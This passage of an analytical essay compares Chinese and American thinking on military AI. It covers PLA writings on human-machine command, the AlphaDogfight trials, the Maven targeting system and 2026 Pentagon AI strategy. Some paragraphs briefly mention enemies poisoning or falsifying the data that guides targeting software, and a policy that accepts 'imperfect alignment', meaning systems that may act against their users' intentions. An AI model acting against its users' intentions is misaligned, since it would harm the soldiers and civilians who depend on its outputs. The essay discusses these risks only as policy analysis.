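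*The Science of Military Strategy* (2020) is somewhere between opinion and policy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, calls it a capstone document on China's current military strategy. The National Defense University, where Li taught, prepared it as a textbook, so it is better evidence of what senior officers learn than a newspaper article would be, but it is not an order to the force. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the book paraphrases Friedrich Engels in holding that warfare evolves "as a reflection of material reality". On that premise, a sufficiently important new technology must eventually change how wars are won. This supports Li's argument, but it does not establish that software will matter more than the people who use it.

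The institute's English version of the 2020 edition came from translation software, and the institute expects it to contain inconsistencies and errors. Any argument that depends on whether the book describes machines as "leading" or "assisting" commanders should be checked against the Chinese text.

### How Chinese authors divide

CNA's researchers surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, and human–machine teaming came up in 34 of them. Most of the authors wanted people to remain in command, while a minority expected machines to replace them completely. The survey therefore does not support the common view that the Chinese military has chosen algorithms while Western forces have chosen teams. The authors widely agreed that AI will speed up the whole OODA loop, and some thought this would increase the advantage of moving first.

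*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), by Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, shows what the Chinese writers disagree about. Iida worked mainly from PLA Daily and similar publications, and found that even Li kept people in the first stage of his scheme. They would make the high-level decisions, which require a certain artistry, while machines processed the data. In the second stage, a "cloud brain" would link scattered units and be central to their command. Li foresaw AI making strategic decisions without human involvement only after further progress.

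Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science gave a more practical answer, also in 2019, by dividing authority according to the level of command:

- In tactical fighting, such as air defence, missile defence and the defence of networks, AI should have command authority because human reactions are too slow. People should still take direct command where the politics are sensitive, the objective is special or the environment is complex.
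- In planning a campaign, commanders could hand over part of the work, including the selection of targets and the allocation of resources.
- In strategy, AI should only assist. People must decide when to start and stop fighting and must control weapons that can kill on a large scale, however good the technology becomes.

These exceptions are very close to Palmer's. An American lieutenant and three Chinese military researchers all started from the worry that humans react too slowly, but none of them argued that machines should decide as a general rule. The speed argument seems to lead people in either country to similar conclusions, that defence against fast attacks should be automated and that humans should control politically dangerous decisions.

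Other authors in Iida's survey put more weight on people. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of a PLA infantry college, described the aim as "collaborative intelligence" between humans and machines. Xu Chunlei and colleagues wanted a "command brain" to join the two. Wang Ronghui, of an academy for armoured forces, argued that people would remain the decisive factor because only they can take the initiative, and big data and deep learning are products of human wisdom. The last reason is weak, since it does not follow from people having designed an algorithm that they should supervise it in battle.

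On the other side, Wang Li, of a state electronics company's research academy, argued that whichever power first achieves the technological breakthrough will set the rules of future war. This comes closer than Li's article to claiming that the better algorithm alone decides the outcome, because it treats being first as decisive. It is also the claim most vulnerable to the objection that software spreads quickly.

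Some Chinese authors fear what faster decisions could lead to. A contributor to PLA Daily (May 2020) described a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to fall behind, so each fields systems before they are reliable. Poisoned data can mislead the algorithms, and several systems may interfere with one another. As decisions get faster and human supervision weakens, each side has more reason to strike first. In the ship example, both navies might remove the approving officer to save 15 seconds. Neither would gain a speed advantage, and both would lose the person who could notice that the target was an airliner.

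The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong took a calmer view in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance", 2020). They agreed that AI speeds up the decision cycle, but saw the result as a better version of informatized war rather than a new stage of warfare. They also expected AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear deterrence.

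Most of these texts predate today's general-purpose models. The newer evidence is thinner and mostly comes from outside China. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements, for the RAND Corporation. They conclude that the PLA wants AI mainly to strengthen its kill chains, by integrating AI throughout them, combining information from different domains, coordinating multiple agents and moving data better. They add that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to see that this integration will be difficult and could create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. *强军利器的人工智能技术* (孙, 2026), a Chinese survey, presents AI as a pillar of a stronger military, but is too general to help determine how officers and machines should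 divide the work.

RAND's finding suggests that the PLA considers the contrast between algorithms and teams less important than its foreign readers do. Similarly, an analysis in War on the Rocks describes the PLA's apparent goal as using algorithms, autonomous systems and human–machine teaming together to adapt its whole network of forces faster than an enemy can.

### The claim that Beijing distrusts its officers

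American officials have sometimes attributed China's interest in military AI to politics rather than speed. Robert Work argued in a December 2015 speech that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and will naturally prefer fully automated systems. If he is right, China would favour better algorithms for reasons largely unrelated to winning battles, and democracies would have a natural advantage in teaming.

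Work was predicting how a type of government would behave, not reporting a Chinese decision. His prediction has some basis, because the PLA's own press has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. An army with that problem might well want a machine to compensate. But CNA found no author in its 52 articles who wanted AI to make up for weak officers. This counts only slightly against the prediction, since an officer writing in a Party-controlled press would have good reason not to say that the Party distrusts officers.

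But a leadership that worries about obedience may be just as reluctant to give authority to software that nobody can fully explain as it is to give it to subordinates. China Brief left open whether PLA commanders would accept a computer's decisions in place of their own. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化*, a 2017 article on China's hopes for an AI revolution in warfare, suggested only that the PLA's strategic culture could lead it to think about AI differently from the US military. Its example was the PLA's tradition of developing concepts through military science, simulation and wargames, which is unrelated to distrust.

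### AlphaDogfight and the flights that followed

Li predicted in 2019 that uncrewed aircraft under AI control would quickly defeat every advanced fighter. An American experiment in August 2020 seemed to support his prediction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in close combat, using only guns. The programs fought opponents that the laboratory had written and then one another. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset, 5–0.

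The score is impressive, but the conditions favoured the program. It received exact information about its opponent's position and movement, which a real aircraft must estimate from imperfect sensors. It also made head-on gun attacks at close range, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because of the danger of collision. In a simulator, that danger has no real consequences. The contest involved no missiles, wingmen or uncertainty about who was an enemy, so it tested fast and accurate flying under fixed rules.

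Real flights followed from December 2022, when DARPA and the US Air Force let AI programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16 in close combat exercises over California. By then engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots were on board, and DARPA said they had not needed to take over during the dogfights. It did not publish who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft in May 2024. In 2025 Saab and Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises at longer range, where missiles matter more than turning. A safety pilot was again on board, and the program signalled to him when to fire.

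These flights addressed one criticism of the simulated trials, since the software now had to cope with a real aircraft, but they did not repeat the 5–0 result in the air. None of them compared a program alone with a pilot and a program working together, so even a published victory would have shown only that the machine was better than the person. The AlphaDogfight Trials themselves came out of a DARPA programme on teaming, which aimed to get pilots to trust the machine enough to leave the manoeuvring to it and manage the wider battle.

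### When the machine directs people

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, 2023) argues that if machines get better at deciding but people are still needed on the ground, the machines may end up giving the instructions. Paul Scharre had popularised the "centaur" as an image for military teams, with a human head directing a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many future teams to resemble the minotaur instead, a human body with a monster's head, because AI has advanced faster at calculation and planning than robots have at moving through difficult terrain and handling objects. A force that wants each partner to do what it does best would therefore let software plan an infantry patrol and send soldiers to carry it out.

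Sparrow and Henschke's argument is more troubling than the argument from speed because it does not depend on split-second fighting. Suppose patrols that follow the software's routes lose fewer soldiers than patrols that choose their own. A commander will find it hard to justify overruling the software, and may eventually stop doing so. She would keep her formal authority, but in practice the software would direct the patrol. Someone who favours human–machine teams for their results can hardly object, because a minotaur, a team directed by the machine, may be the most effective team available.

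The software directing a patrol has only the data from its sensors and reports, while a soldier in the street can see that a child with a gun has just picked it up. Having to wait for the software to detect this makes the team slower and worse, but if the soldier may act on what he sees, he is no longer only carrying out the machine's decisions. The division of strengths on which Sparrow and Henschke rely therefore suits routes, timing and supplies better than it suits the decision to shoot, because moving and judging are hard to separate in close fighting.

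Deception is also more dangerous in such a team. An enemy who feeds false data to software directing fifty patrols can endanger all of them, while a soldier who misreads a street endangers only his own. Someone must still be responsible for the result. Palmer, who wants machines to take over many engagement decisions, insists that people keep ultimate responsibility for them. But it would be unfair to hold a lieutenant responsible for following software when her superiors would have punished her for ignoring it.

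None of this rules out minotaur teams, and mild versions exist in civilian life, where delivery drivers follow routes chosen by software. An army that used minotaur teams would depend more on the quality of its algorithm than one that used centaur teams. But it would also need soldiers who could tell when an instruction no longer fitted the situation, and officers who would support them when they disobeyed it.

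## The argument that organisation, data and training decide

Whether officers support a soldier who disobeys the software depends on how an army trains, promotes and punishes people, which neither the soldier's patrol nor the software's programmers control. Some analysts therefore argue that both the algorithm and the small team depend on the military institution, which collects the data, trains the operators, rewrites the procedures and pays for the next version of the software. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) criticises commentators on American targeting in Iran for fixating on what the technology can do and neglecting the organisation that uses it.

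### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, borrow from economics the idea that when something becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as roads did when cars became cheap. They divide a decision into four parts, according to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works. For example, a drone films a lorry (data), software reports that the lorry is probably a missile launcher (prediction), an officer decides whether destroying it is worth the risk of a mistake (judgement), and an aircraft strikes (action). Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, but it does not supply the data or decide what is worth doing, so data and judgement become more valuable.

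A small calculation shows why prediction cannot replace judgement. Let *p* be the probability that the lorry is a launcher, *B* the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a civilian lorry. A strike is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *p* is 90%, the strike is worthwhile as long as the harm of a mistake is less than nine times the value of a success. An officer who thinks a mistake is five times as bad as a success is good will strike, and one who thinks it is twenty times as bad will not. The software can estimate *p*, but neither officer can tell from the footage who is right.

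The same calculation also supports an objection. If better software raises *p* to 99%, the limit rises from 9 to 99 and both officers strike. Their disagreement no longer affects the outcome, so judgement is less valuable in this case. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion holds only if many predictions in war remain uncertain, or if easier prediction gives officers many more cases to judge.

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives reasons to expect uncertainty in war by contrasting it with the commercial settings where AI has succeeded. Companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems and laws that they and their competitors obey, while wars are rare, confusing and often lawless. Data from elsewhere may not help. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of an economics book that Goldfarb co-wrote, warns against treating recordings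 of Tesla drivers as a guide to how soldiers drive tanks. An army has to produce much of its own data and get its units to share it, which no single crew can do.

According to the article's abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), armed forces that adopt AI will also become more complex, and their enemies will attack their data and judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect friction and controversy rather than the rapid robotic wars predicted in the argument from speed. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they had already described good judgement as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability, because it also gives the enemy a target.

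Machines might learn judgement too. Designers of a self-driving car can turn a choice into a prediction by asking what a human driver would do if a truck pulled out. Similarly, with enough records of what good commanders chose, software could predict an officer's decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes a former technology chief of Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for intelligence and targeting, as saying that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. This objection is strong for choices that crews make thousands of times, such as which incoming drone to shoot first, but much weaker for a decision to widen a war, because there are few earlier cases and the people who made those decisions had other aims.

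### Why some forces change faster

Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why institutions matter, but not what would stop a rival from building equally good ones. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offered an answer in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its price and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. A weapon that fits into existing units soon reaches anyone who can pay for it. An innovation that needs new careers and threatens old specialisms spreads slowly even if it is cheap, because influential people stand to lose from it. If AI is an innovation of this kind, a well-organised force could keep its lead even while algorithms spread. Kaushal and colleagues cite Horowitz in making a related point, that the branches of a single force adopt technology at different rates, which limits what the whole force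 gains.

Horowitz's theory is about who adopts an innovation, not who wins, and a force can reorganise itself thoroughly around a bad idea. Ukraine's rapid adaptation also suggests that war shortens delays. A more serious difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that software may reduce how much a force has to reorganise. Kaushal and colleagues expect some tasks to need less training when machines help, and note that technology has made non-specialist units in Ukraine more lethal. A rival with such software would not have to copy the leader's organisation.

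### The 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system for targeting. The corps deploys to crises at short notice. Maven combines images and other sensor data, marks possible targets, and carries a strike request from the analyst to the commander and then to the firing unit.

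The corps changed the software and its own procedures together, through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement and now take place three times a year. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match exercises, and company engineers sat beside the soldiers in training and on deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. At other times operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether the software met its development milestones. C4ISRNET reports that, after years of adjustment, the corps can pass on a target in under a minute.

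The software behind these gains was worse than people at recognising targets. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in tests it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for the corps's analysts. Much of the benefit probably came from having the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such systems analysts spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. If he is roughly right, instant analysis would have saved them about 3% of their time, while putting all the data in one place could have saved most of the rest.

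But software also put it in one place, so a supporter of better algorithms can claim part of that saving. CSIS also repeats an anonymous official's claim, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. The claim is about speed, not accuracy, and CSIS cites no test to support the numbers.

### Twenty people against two thousand

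Probasco's best-known claim is that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. She gives no source, method or measure of performance for the comparison.

The larger number probably covers far more than one cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. The centre ran a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling, transport and reconnaissance flights. Only 842 missions, about 28 a day, were against time-sensitive or other fleeting targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* says the cell that handled these urgent targets worked with other planners in the centre before an attack went ahead. Probasco may therefore have compared a small cell with a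 whole headquarters, although no source confirms where her figure came from.

The two groups also worked under different conditions. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the team in 2003 had to estimate the danger to civilians before a strike. Scarlet Dragon finishes with live fire at practice targets, where a wrong estimate kills nobody. The corps also had an interest in the result, since it supported the study, shared its data and let the researchers attend its training.

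The claim has become less accurate as it has been retold. Tech Brew turned the 2,000 staff into 2,000 intelligence analysts and applied the comparison to the war in Iran. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, relaying The Economist, reports a smaller reduction. Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, described a classified study in which Maven cut the number of people needed to plan a campaign the size of the Iraq War by 90%. His figure is for a different task, and outsiders cannot check it either. Maven very likely greatly reduces the staff needed, but the evidence does not support a hundredfold reduction.

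Even a reliable figure would not show that organisation produced the saving. The corps received new software, resident engineers, frequent exercises and senior leaders' protection at about the same time, and Probasco had no similar corps with only the software to compare it with. Maven's growth may eventually make that comparison possible. CSIS infers about 80,000 users in 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, and few of them can have had the corps's engineers and exercises. If their units perform just as well, the software accounts for most of the saving.

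Army leaders now hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. As Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory predicts, easier prediction has produced more cases than people can comfortably judge.

The corps's difficulties also fit Horowitz's theory. The Pentagon had intended the project's money for intelligence analysis, and moving it to artillery set the intelligence and artillery communities against each other. Soldiers doubted that the software worked, and some officials treated the companies' staff as "dirty contractors". Cukor and O'Callaghan succeeded with the backing of a deputy secretary of defense and several generals. The lessons may not have spread widely. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon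 still had no framework for its wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across the services, and that awareness of lessons from earlier experiments was limited.

### Learning the habits of a machine

Engineers and exercises helped the corps partly because soldiers need time to get used to a new partner. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), which US Army Futures Command sponsored, compares this with how soldiers get used to one another. In the best small units, soldiers can recognise one another in the dark by outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style. RAND's researchers expect the army to learn from civilian uses of AI, but only after adapting them substantially to military conditions.

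Many defence researchers have tried to build trust by making software explain its reasoning. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, objects that in repeated experiments explanations made people defer to the machine more often without making the team more accurate. He reasons that an explanation shows people who cannot work out the right answer only that the software has been thorough, and that people who can work it out do not need one. The second claim goes too far, because an explanation can reveal a mistake that an expert would recognise but had not thought to look for.

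Ryseff instead recommends that soldiers work with prototypes in realistic exercises until they know the machine's strengths and weaknesses as they would a colleague's. This could conflict with the corps's method, since software that changes every 90 days may behave differently just as its users have got used to it. A corps that holds regular exercises and has engineers on hand can keep up with the changes, but a battalion that receives updates without either may be better off with older software that it understands.

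Ryseff also wants the armed forces to judge software by what it adds to the team. His example is detecting roadside bombs. The numbers here are invented and leave out false alarms. Soldiers find 70 of 100 bombs unaided. One model finds 80, but the soldiers would have found 68 of those anyway, so together they find 82. A second model finds only 20, all well hidden bombs that the soldiers missed, so together they find 90. The first model would score higher on any test of the software alone, but the second saves more lives. Procurement officials write the test, so the soldiers do not choose between the models.

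### Whether Western habits are an advantage

Kaushal and colleagues apply the institutional argument to rivalry with China and Russia. They expect no obvious and lasting Western lead in AI, so they look for an advantage in military habits. They write that British and American forces trust their people to adapt and innovate at the lowest level, have experience of combining different arms, and are free of the endemic corruption, loyalty-based promotion and heavy censorship found in authoritarian states. They argue that competitors would therefore struggle to match Western performance "even with the same underlying technology".

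This argument assumes much of what it should show. Kaushal and colleagues relied mainly on three workshops, held simultaneously in London and Washington, about which capabilities Western forces could field and how to introduce them, supplemented by a literature review and consultations with experts. They did not compare Chinese and Western units that used similar software. Chinese newspapers' complaints about weak commanders are evidence of a problem in the PLA, but they do not show that the problem will last or that AI cannot compensate for it.

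Delegation may not be the best way to use AI. Commanders delegate partly because a distant headquarters cannot absorb everything its units see. The PLA hopes that AI will remove this bottleneck and let theatre commanders control tactical formations directly. If that works, China could benefit from AI without copying Western habits. But if an enemy cuts communications, junior officers who are used to deciding for themselves should do better than those who depend on headquarters. Kaushal and colleagues concede that which approach to command holds more promise "remains to be seen". They also note that algorithmic trading gave individual traders more control but made the market as a whole less predictable, and warn that the same could happen to an army of independent small units.

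The Maven case also fits poorly with their account of Western forces. Cukor and O'Callaghan were colonels, well above the lowest level, yet they still needed powerful protectors to overcome resistance within their own institution. Protection would have mattered less in a military that readily trusted its people to innovate.

### A third position or a larger team

The institutional argument differs from the argument for human–machine teams because the members of such a team share a task. Treating a whole force as one team, with data engineers, trainers and procurement officials as members, would group together people who do not share a task, such as a gunner and a contracts officer in Washington.

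The two arguments also lead to different predictions. Suppose a skilled crew and its software move to a force that has poor data, few exercises and no contact with the developers. If skill matters more, the crew should keep its advantage. If the institution matters more, the advantage should shrink as the weather changes, the enemy adopts new decoys and nobody updates the software. A war of a few days might be too short to show the difference. In a long war, a force with weaker crews and faster updates should catch up.

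A separate test of the institutional argument against the case for better algorithms would be to give two forces the same improved model on the same day. Neither would have a better algorithm, but if the institutional argument is right, the force with better data and quicker procedures would gain more. The Pentagon met a version of this problem in 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic, whose language models were the only ones working inside Maven on classified networks. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that he could not easily turn on a few other models, because fitting one into those systems takes a lot of work.

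## How United States doctrine has shifted

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has aimed to give its forces each new AI model within 30 days of its public release, however hard the model is to fit into a system such as Maven. Ten years earlier its leaders talked mainly about how people and machines would fight together. They have never withdrawn that idea, and several programmes are still based on it. But in the main American strategies of 2026, success is measured largely by how quickly the armed forces adopt new software.

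### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would look for a third "offset", an advantage that makes up for an opponent's strengths elsewhere. The first offset, in the 1950s, set American nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army. The second, from the 1970s, relied on precision weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China and Russia had precise missiles of their own. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomy at the centre of the third offset, and in speeches in late 2015 he listed five kinds of system:

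- Learning machines: software that finds patterns in more data than a staff could read, such as signs of a coming attack, or that defends a network faster than people can react.
- Human–machine collaboration: a machine helps a person decide. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from its sensors and shows the pilot a single picture in the helmet.
- Assisted human operations: wearable electronics, displays and powered suits help one person do a physical job.
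- Human–machine combat teaming: crewed and uncrewed vehicles share a task, as when the crew of an Apache helicopter scouts with a Gray Eagle drone.
- Networked semi-autonomous weapons: missiles and bombs share data and keep working when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

Kaushal and colleagues later distinguished collaboration from teaming in almost the same way. Only the middle three items need a person working with the machine. Software that stops a cyber attack before anyone notices it, or a missile that navigates despite jamming, is valuable mainly because the software is good. So the strategy that made teaming famous was also a plan to develop better algorithms.

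Work accepted that rivals could buy much of the same commercial technology, so he presented teaming as an American strength that came from people. He argued that young Americans, who had grown up with digital devices in a democracy, would use the technology with more initiative than young people raised under authoritarian rule. He had no more evidence for this than for his related prediction that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation.

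The phrase "third offset" largely disappeared after Work left office in 2017, although Project Maven, which he had set up that spring, survived. Under the Biden administration, the Department of Defense already emphasized adoption and speed in the title of its 2023 *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". Decision advantage means the ability to decide better and sooner than an enemy.

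### Robots in front of soldiers and pilots

The Army's version of teaming was the human–machine integrated formation, a unit in which ground robots and drones move ahead of the soldiers. A robot crosses open ground or clears an obstacle, the enemy gives away its position by shooting at the robot, and the soldiers respond. The aim, in the Army phrase that Ryseff quotes, was to stop trading "blood for first contact". The Army tried the idea at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2024.

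The Air Force's version of human–machine teaming is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. Wargamers often used it as a decoy, a jammer or a source of radar signals, all roles in which it could be lost. The Air Force now also expects it to attack targets in the air and on the ground.

In 2024 the Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, said that the military that masters human–machine teaming "is going to have a critical advantage", as quoted by Ryseff. General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command, expected such teaming to bring a dramatic evolution in military operations, and possibly a revolution. Allvin's statement resembles the British one of 2018, but he did not say that teaming would matter more than software quality.

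Ryseff doubts that these programmes could produce a revolution. Giving the same dangerous tasks to robots instead of people saves lives, but he thinks large gains require people and machines to each contribute skills the other lacks. The decoy, for example, does its job if it draws a missile away from a fighter, whether or not the pilot works well with it.

A pilot who directs several CCAs depends on both teamwork and software. In the British trials of 2016, operators managed four or five machines only when none of the machines needed concentration, and a fighter pilot also has her own aircraft to fly. The Air Force expects the CCA's software to let her manage more than one. Larger teams therefore depend on better algorithms, so the two cannot be separate items in the budget.

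Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*, and the Pentagon requested nearly $1 billion to buy the aircraft in fiscal year 2027. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, used a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 500 advanced fighters. His successor, Troy Meink, plans to have more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, which at the same ratio would be enough for about 75 fighters.

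In May 2025 the Army dropped its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle, and that October it merged Army Futures Command into a larger command. Responsibility for robots may now move away from the individual services. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, its job is to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to the whole military. In June a Senate committee had proposed a similar command that would also write doctrine and run joint training.

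### The "AI-first" memorandum

Hegseth set the current direction in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026. In it, he ordered every part of the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, to help create an "AI-first" force. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human–machine teaming".

He started seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who must show progress every month. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find new ways to fight with and against AI. Agent Network covers the use of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, in everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Two projects concern intelligence, and one of them aims to turn information about enemy technology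 into weapons "in hours not years". The last two put commercial AI models and agents into the department's everyday work.

Parts of the memorandum favour better algorithms. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and made delivery within 30 days of release a primary criterion for buying them. The other primary criterion is a model's "objectivity", and his AI office had 90 days to create tests for it. Neither criterion measures how well an officer performs with the model. A buyer could apply both and still choose a model that helps the officer less, like the one in Ryseff's example, which mostly found bombs that soldiers would have found anyway.

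Other parts are about people and organisation. Hegseth told each service chief and regional commander to appoint someone to develop AI alongside ways of fighting. He wanted units to try software in the field and give feedback within days, and staff to redesign their procedures as if AI had existed when their predecessors wrote them. He also wrote that "small, accountable teams will win over process". He was referring to teams of developers, not officers working with machines, but the sentence seems to conflict with Kasparov's conclusion that the better process wins.

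The strongest theme is speed of adoption. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and ordered his AI office to measure how fast the projects put software into use. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Measuring mission effect could capture team effectiveness if the department finds a good way to do it, but usage is far easier to count.

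Adoption deserves separate treatment because a comparison of finished teams leaves out the time it takes to build them. Take the image analyst who is right on 70 images in 100 alone, 85 with the software and 93 after training. Suppose that she works unaided until her training ends. Over one year, a force that hands her the software on the first day averages 85. If training takes *m* months, the other force averages

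(70*m* + 93(12 − *m*)) / 12,

which is more than 85 only if *m* is below about 4.2 months. Hegseth's impatience is reasonable if war is close or training is slow. If war comes after the training ends, the second force enters it 8 images ahead. And a force can issue the software at once and train her while she uses it, which is better than either.

Frequent new models weaken that combination. An analyst who has learned when to overrule one model may have to relearn this after another replaces it. Hegseth ordered the department to support rapid updates at every level, but set no minimum time for crews to practise with a new model before relying on it.

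Hegseth's most quoted sentence is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its users or makers intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and since the passage is about cycle times, he could also have meant agreement between offices and plans. The first meaning would be more serious, because he would be accepting that some systems will act against their users' intentions.

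### What the services did with it

The services have not all put speed first. Hegseth had asked each for a plan to hire and develop AI staff, and the Air Force approved its plan in April. Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026) reports that specialists will be able to advance as technical experts without becoming managers, and that people in AI jobs must demonstrate their skills, where completing a course used to be enough. The plan also aims to give all personnel a basic knowledge of AI. Phillips-Levine and colleagues recommended this kind of investment in people.

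Air Force Materiel Command, which develops, buys and maintains the service's equipment, is even more cautious. Its plan has four phases, and the command must meet the criteria for each before starting the next. It will first spend about six months listing its data, AI projects and skills, then assign responsibilities, then train people, and finally promote approved software across the command. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command's strategy also tells staff to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, although Hegseth had ordered his AI office to bring existing guidance into line with his memorandum.

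The command calls the technology "super intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official writing, and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes continue unchanged. The new label therefore does not mean that machines have reached the level at which the British ministry expected its reasoning to stop applying.

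### GenAI.mil and its users

The most visible result of the drive for adoption is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Hegseth launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department has since added other companies' models. Users can research a subject, format documents and analyse images or video. Military Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025) reports that the department offered free training to all employees.

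Published figures for the use of GenAI.mil disagree. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* gives 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at launch. By the department's own count, reported in ExecutiveGov's *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil*, more than 1.6 million people used the site at least once in its first six months and sent "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 99 million prompts would average about 62 per person, or one every three days, so the 1.5 million is probably also a total rather than a daily figure. That would still be half of the three million personnel Hegseth wanted to reach.

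Adoption on this scale is an achievement for a large bureaucracy, but some of those counted as users may have done no more than ask the site to shorten one email. The department says that some users have cut tasks from months to days. Even if this is true, it does not show whether the finished work was as good.

### The Navy's learning cycle

In July 2026 the Department of the Navy, which also oversees the Marine Corps, published its own seven-page strategy. *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (Department of the Navy, 2026) calls it a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet. The strategy repeats Hegseth's emphasis on speed, but it focuses on how fast a force learns and covers that in more detail than the January memorandum does.

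Its method is the "Bits2Effects Cycle", which GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* sets out in five stages:

1. Sensors, weapons and ships record raw data automatically instead of discarding it.
2. The data travels to a place that can process it, even when the enemy disrupts communications.
3. Software marks how secret the data is and controls who may use it.
4. Engineers and operators analyse it and build something from it with AI tools.
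5. The Navy tests the result, sends it to the fleet as an update or a new tactic, and collects data on how it performs.

The Navy's main measure is Mean Time to Effect, the average time between recording new data and achieving a military result. According to MeriTalk, each stage of the cycle depends on the one before it, so the Navy can look for the stage that causes the delay.

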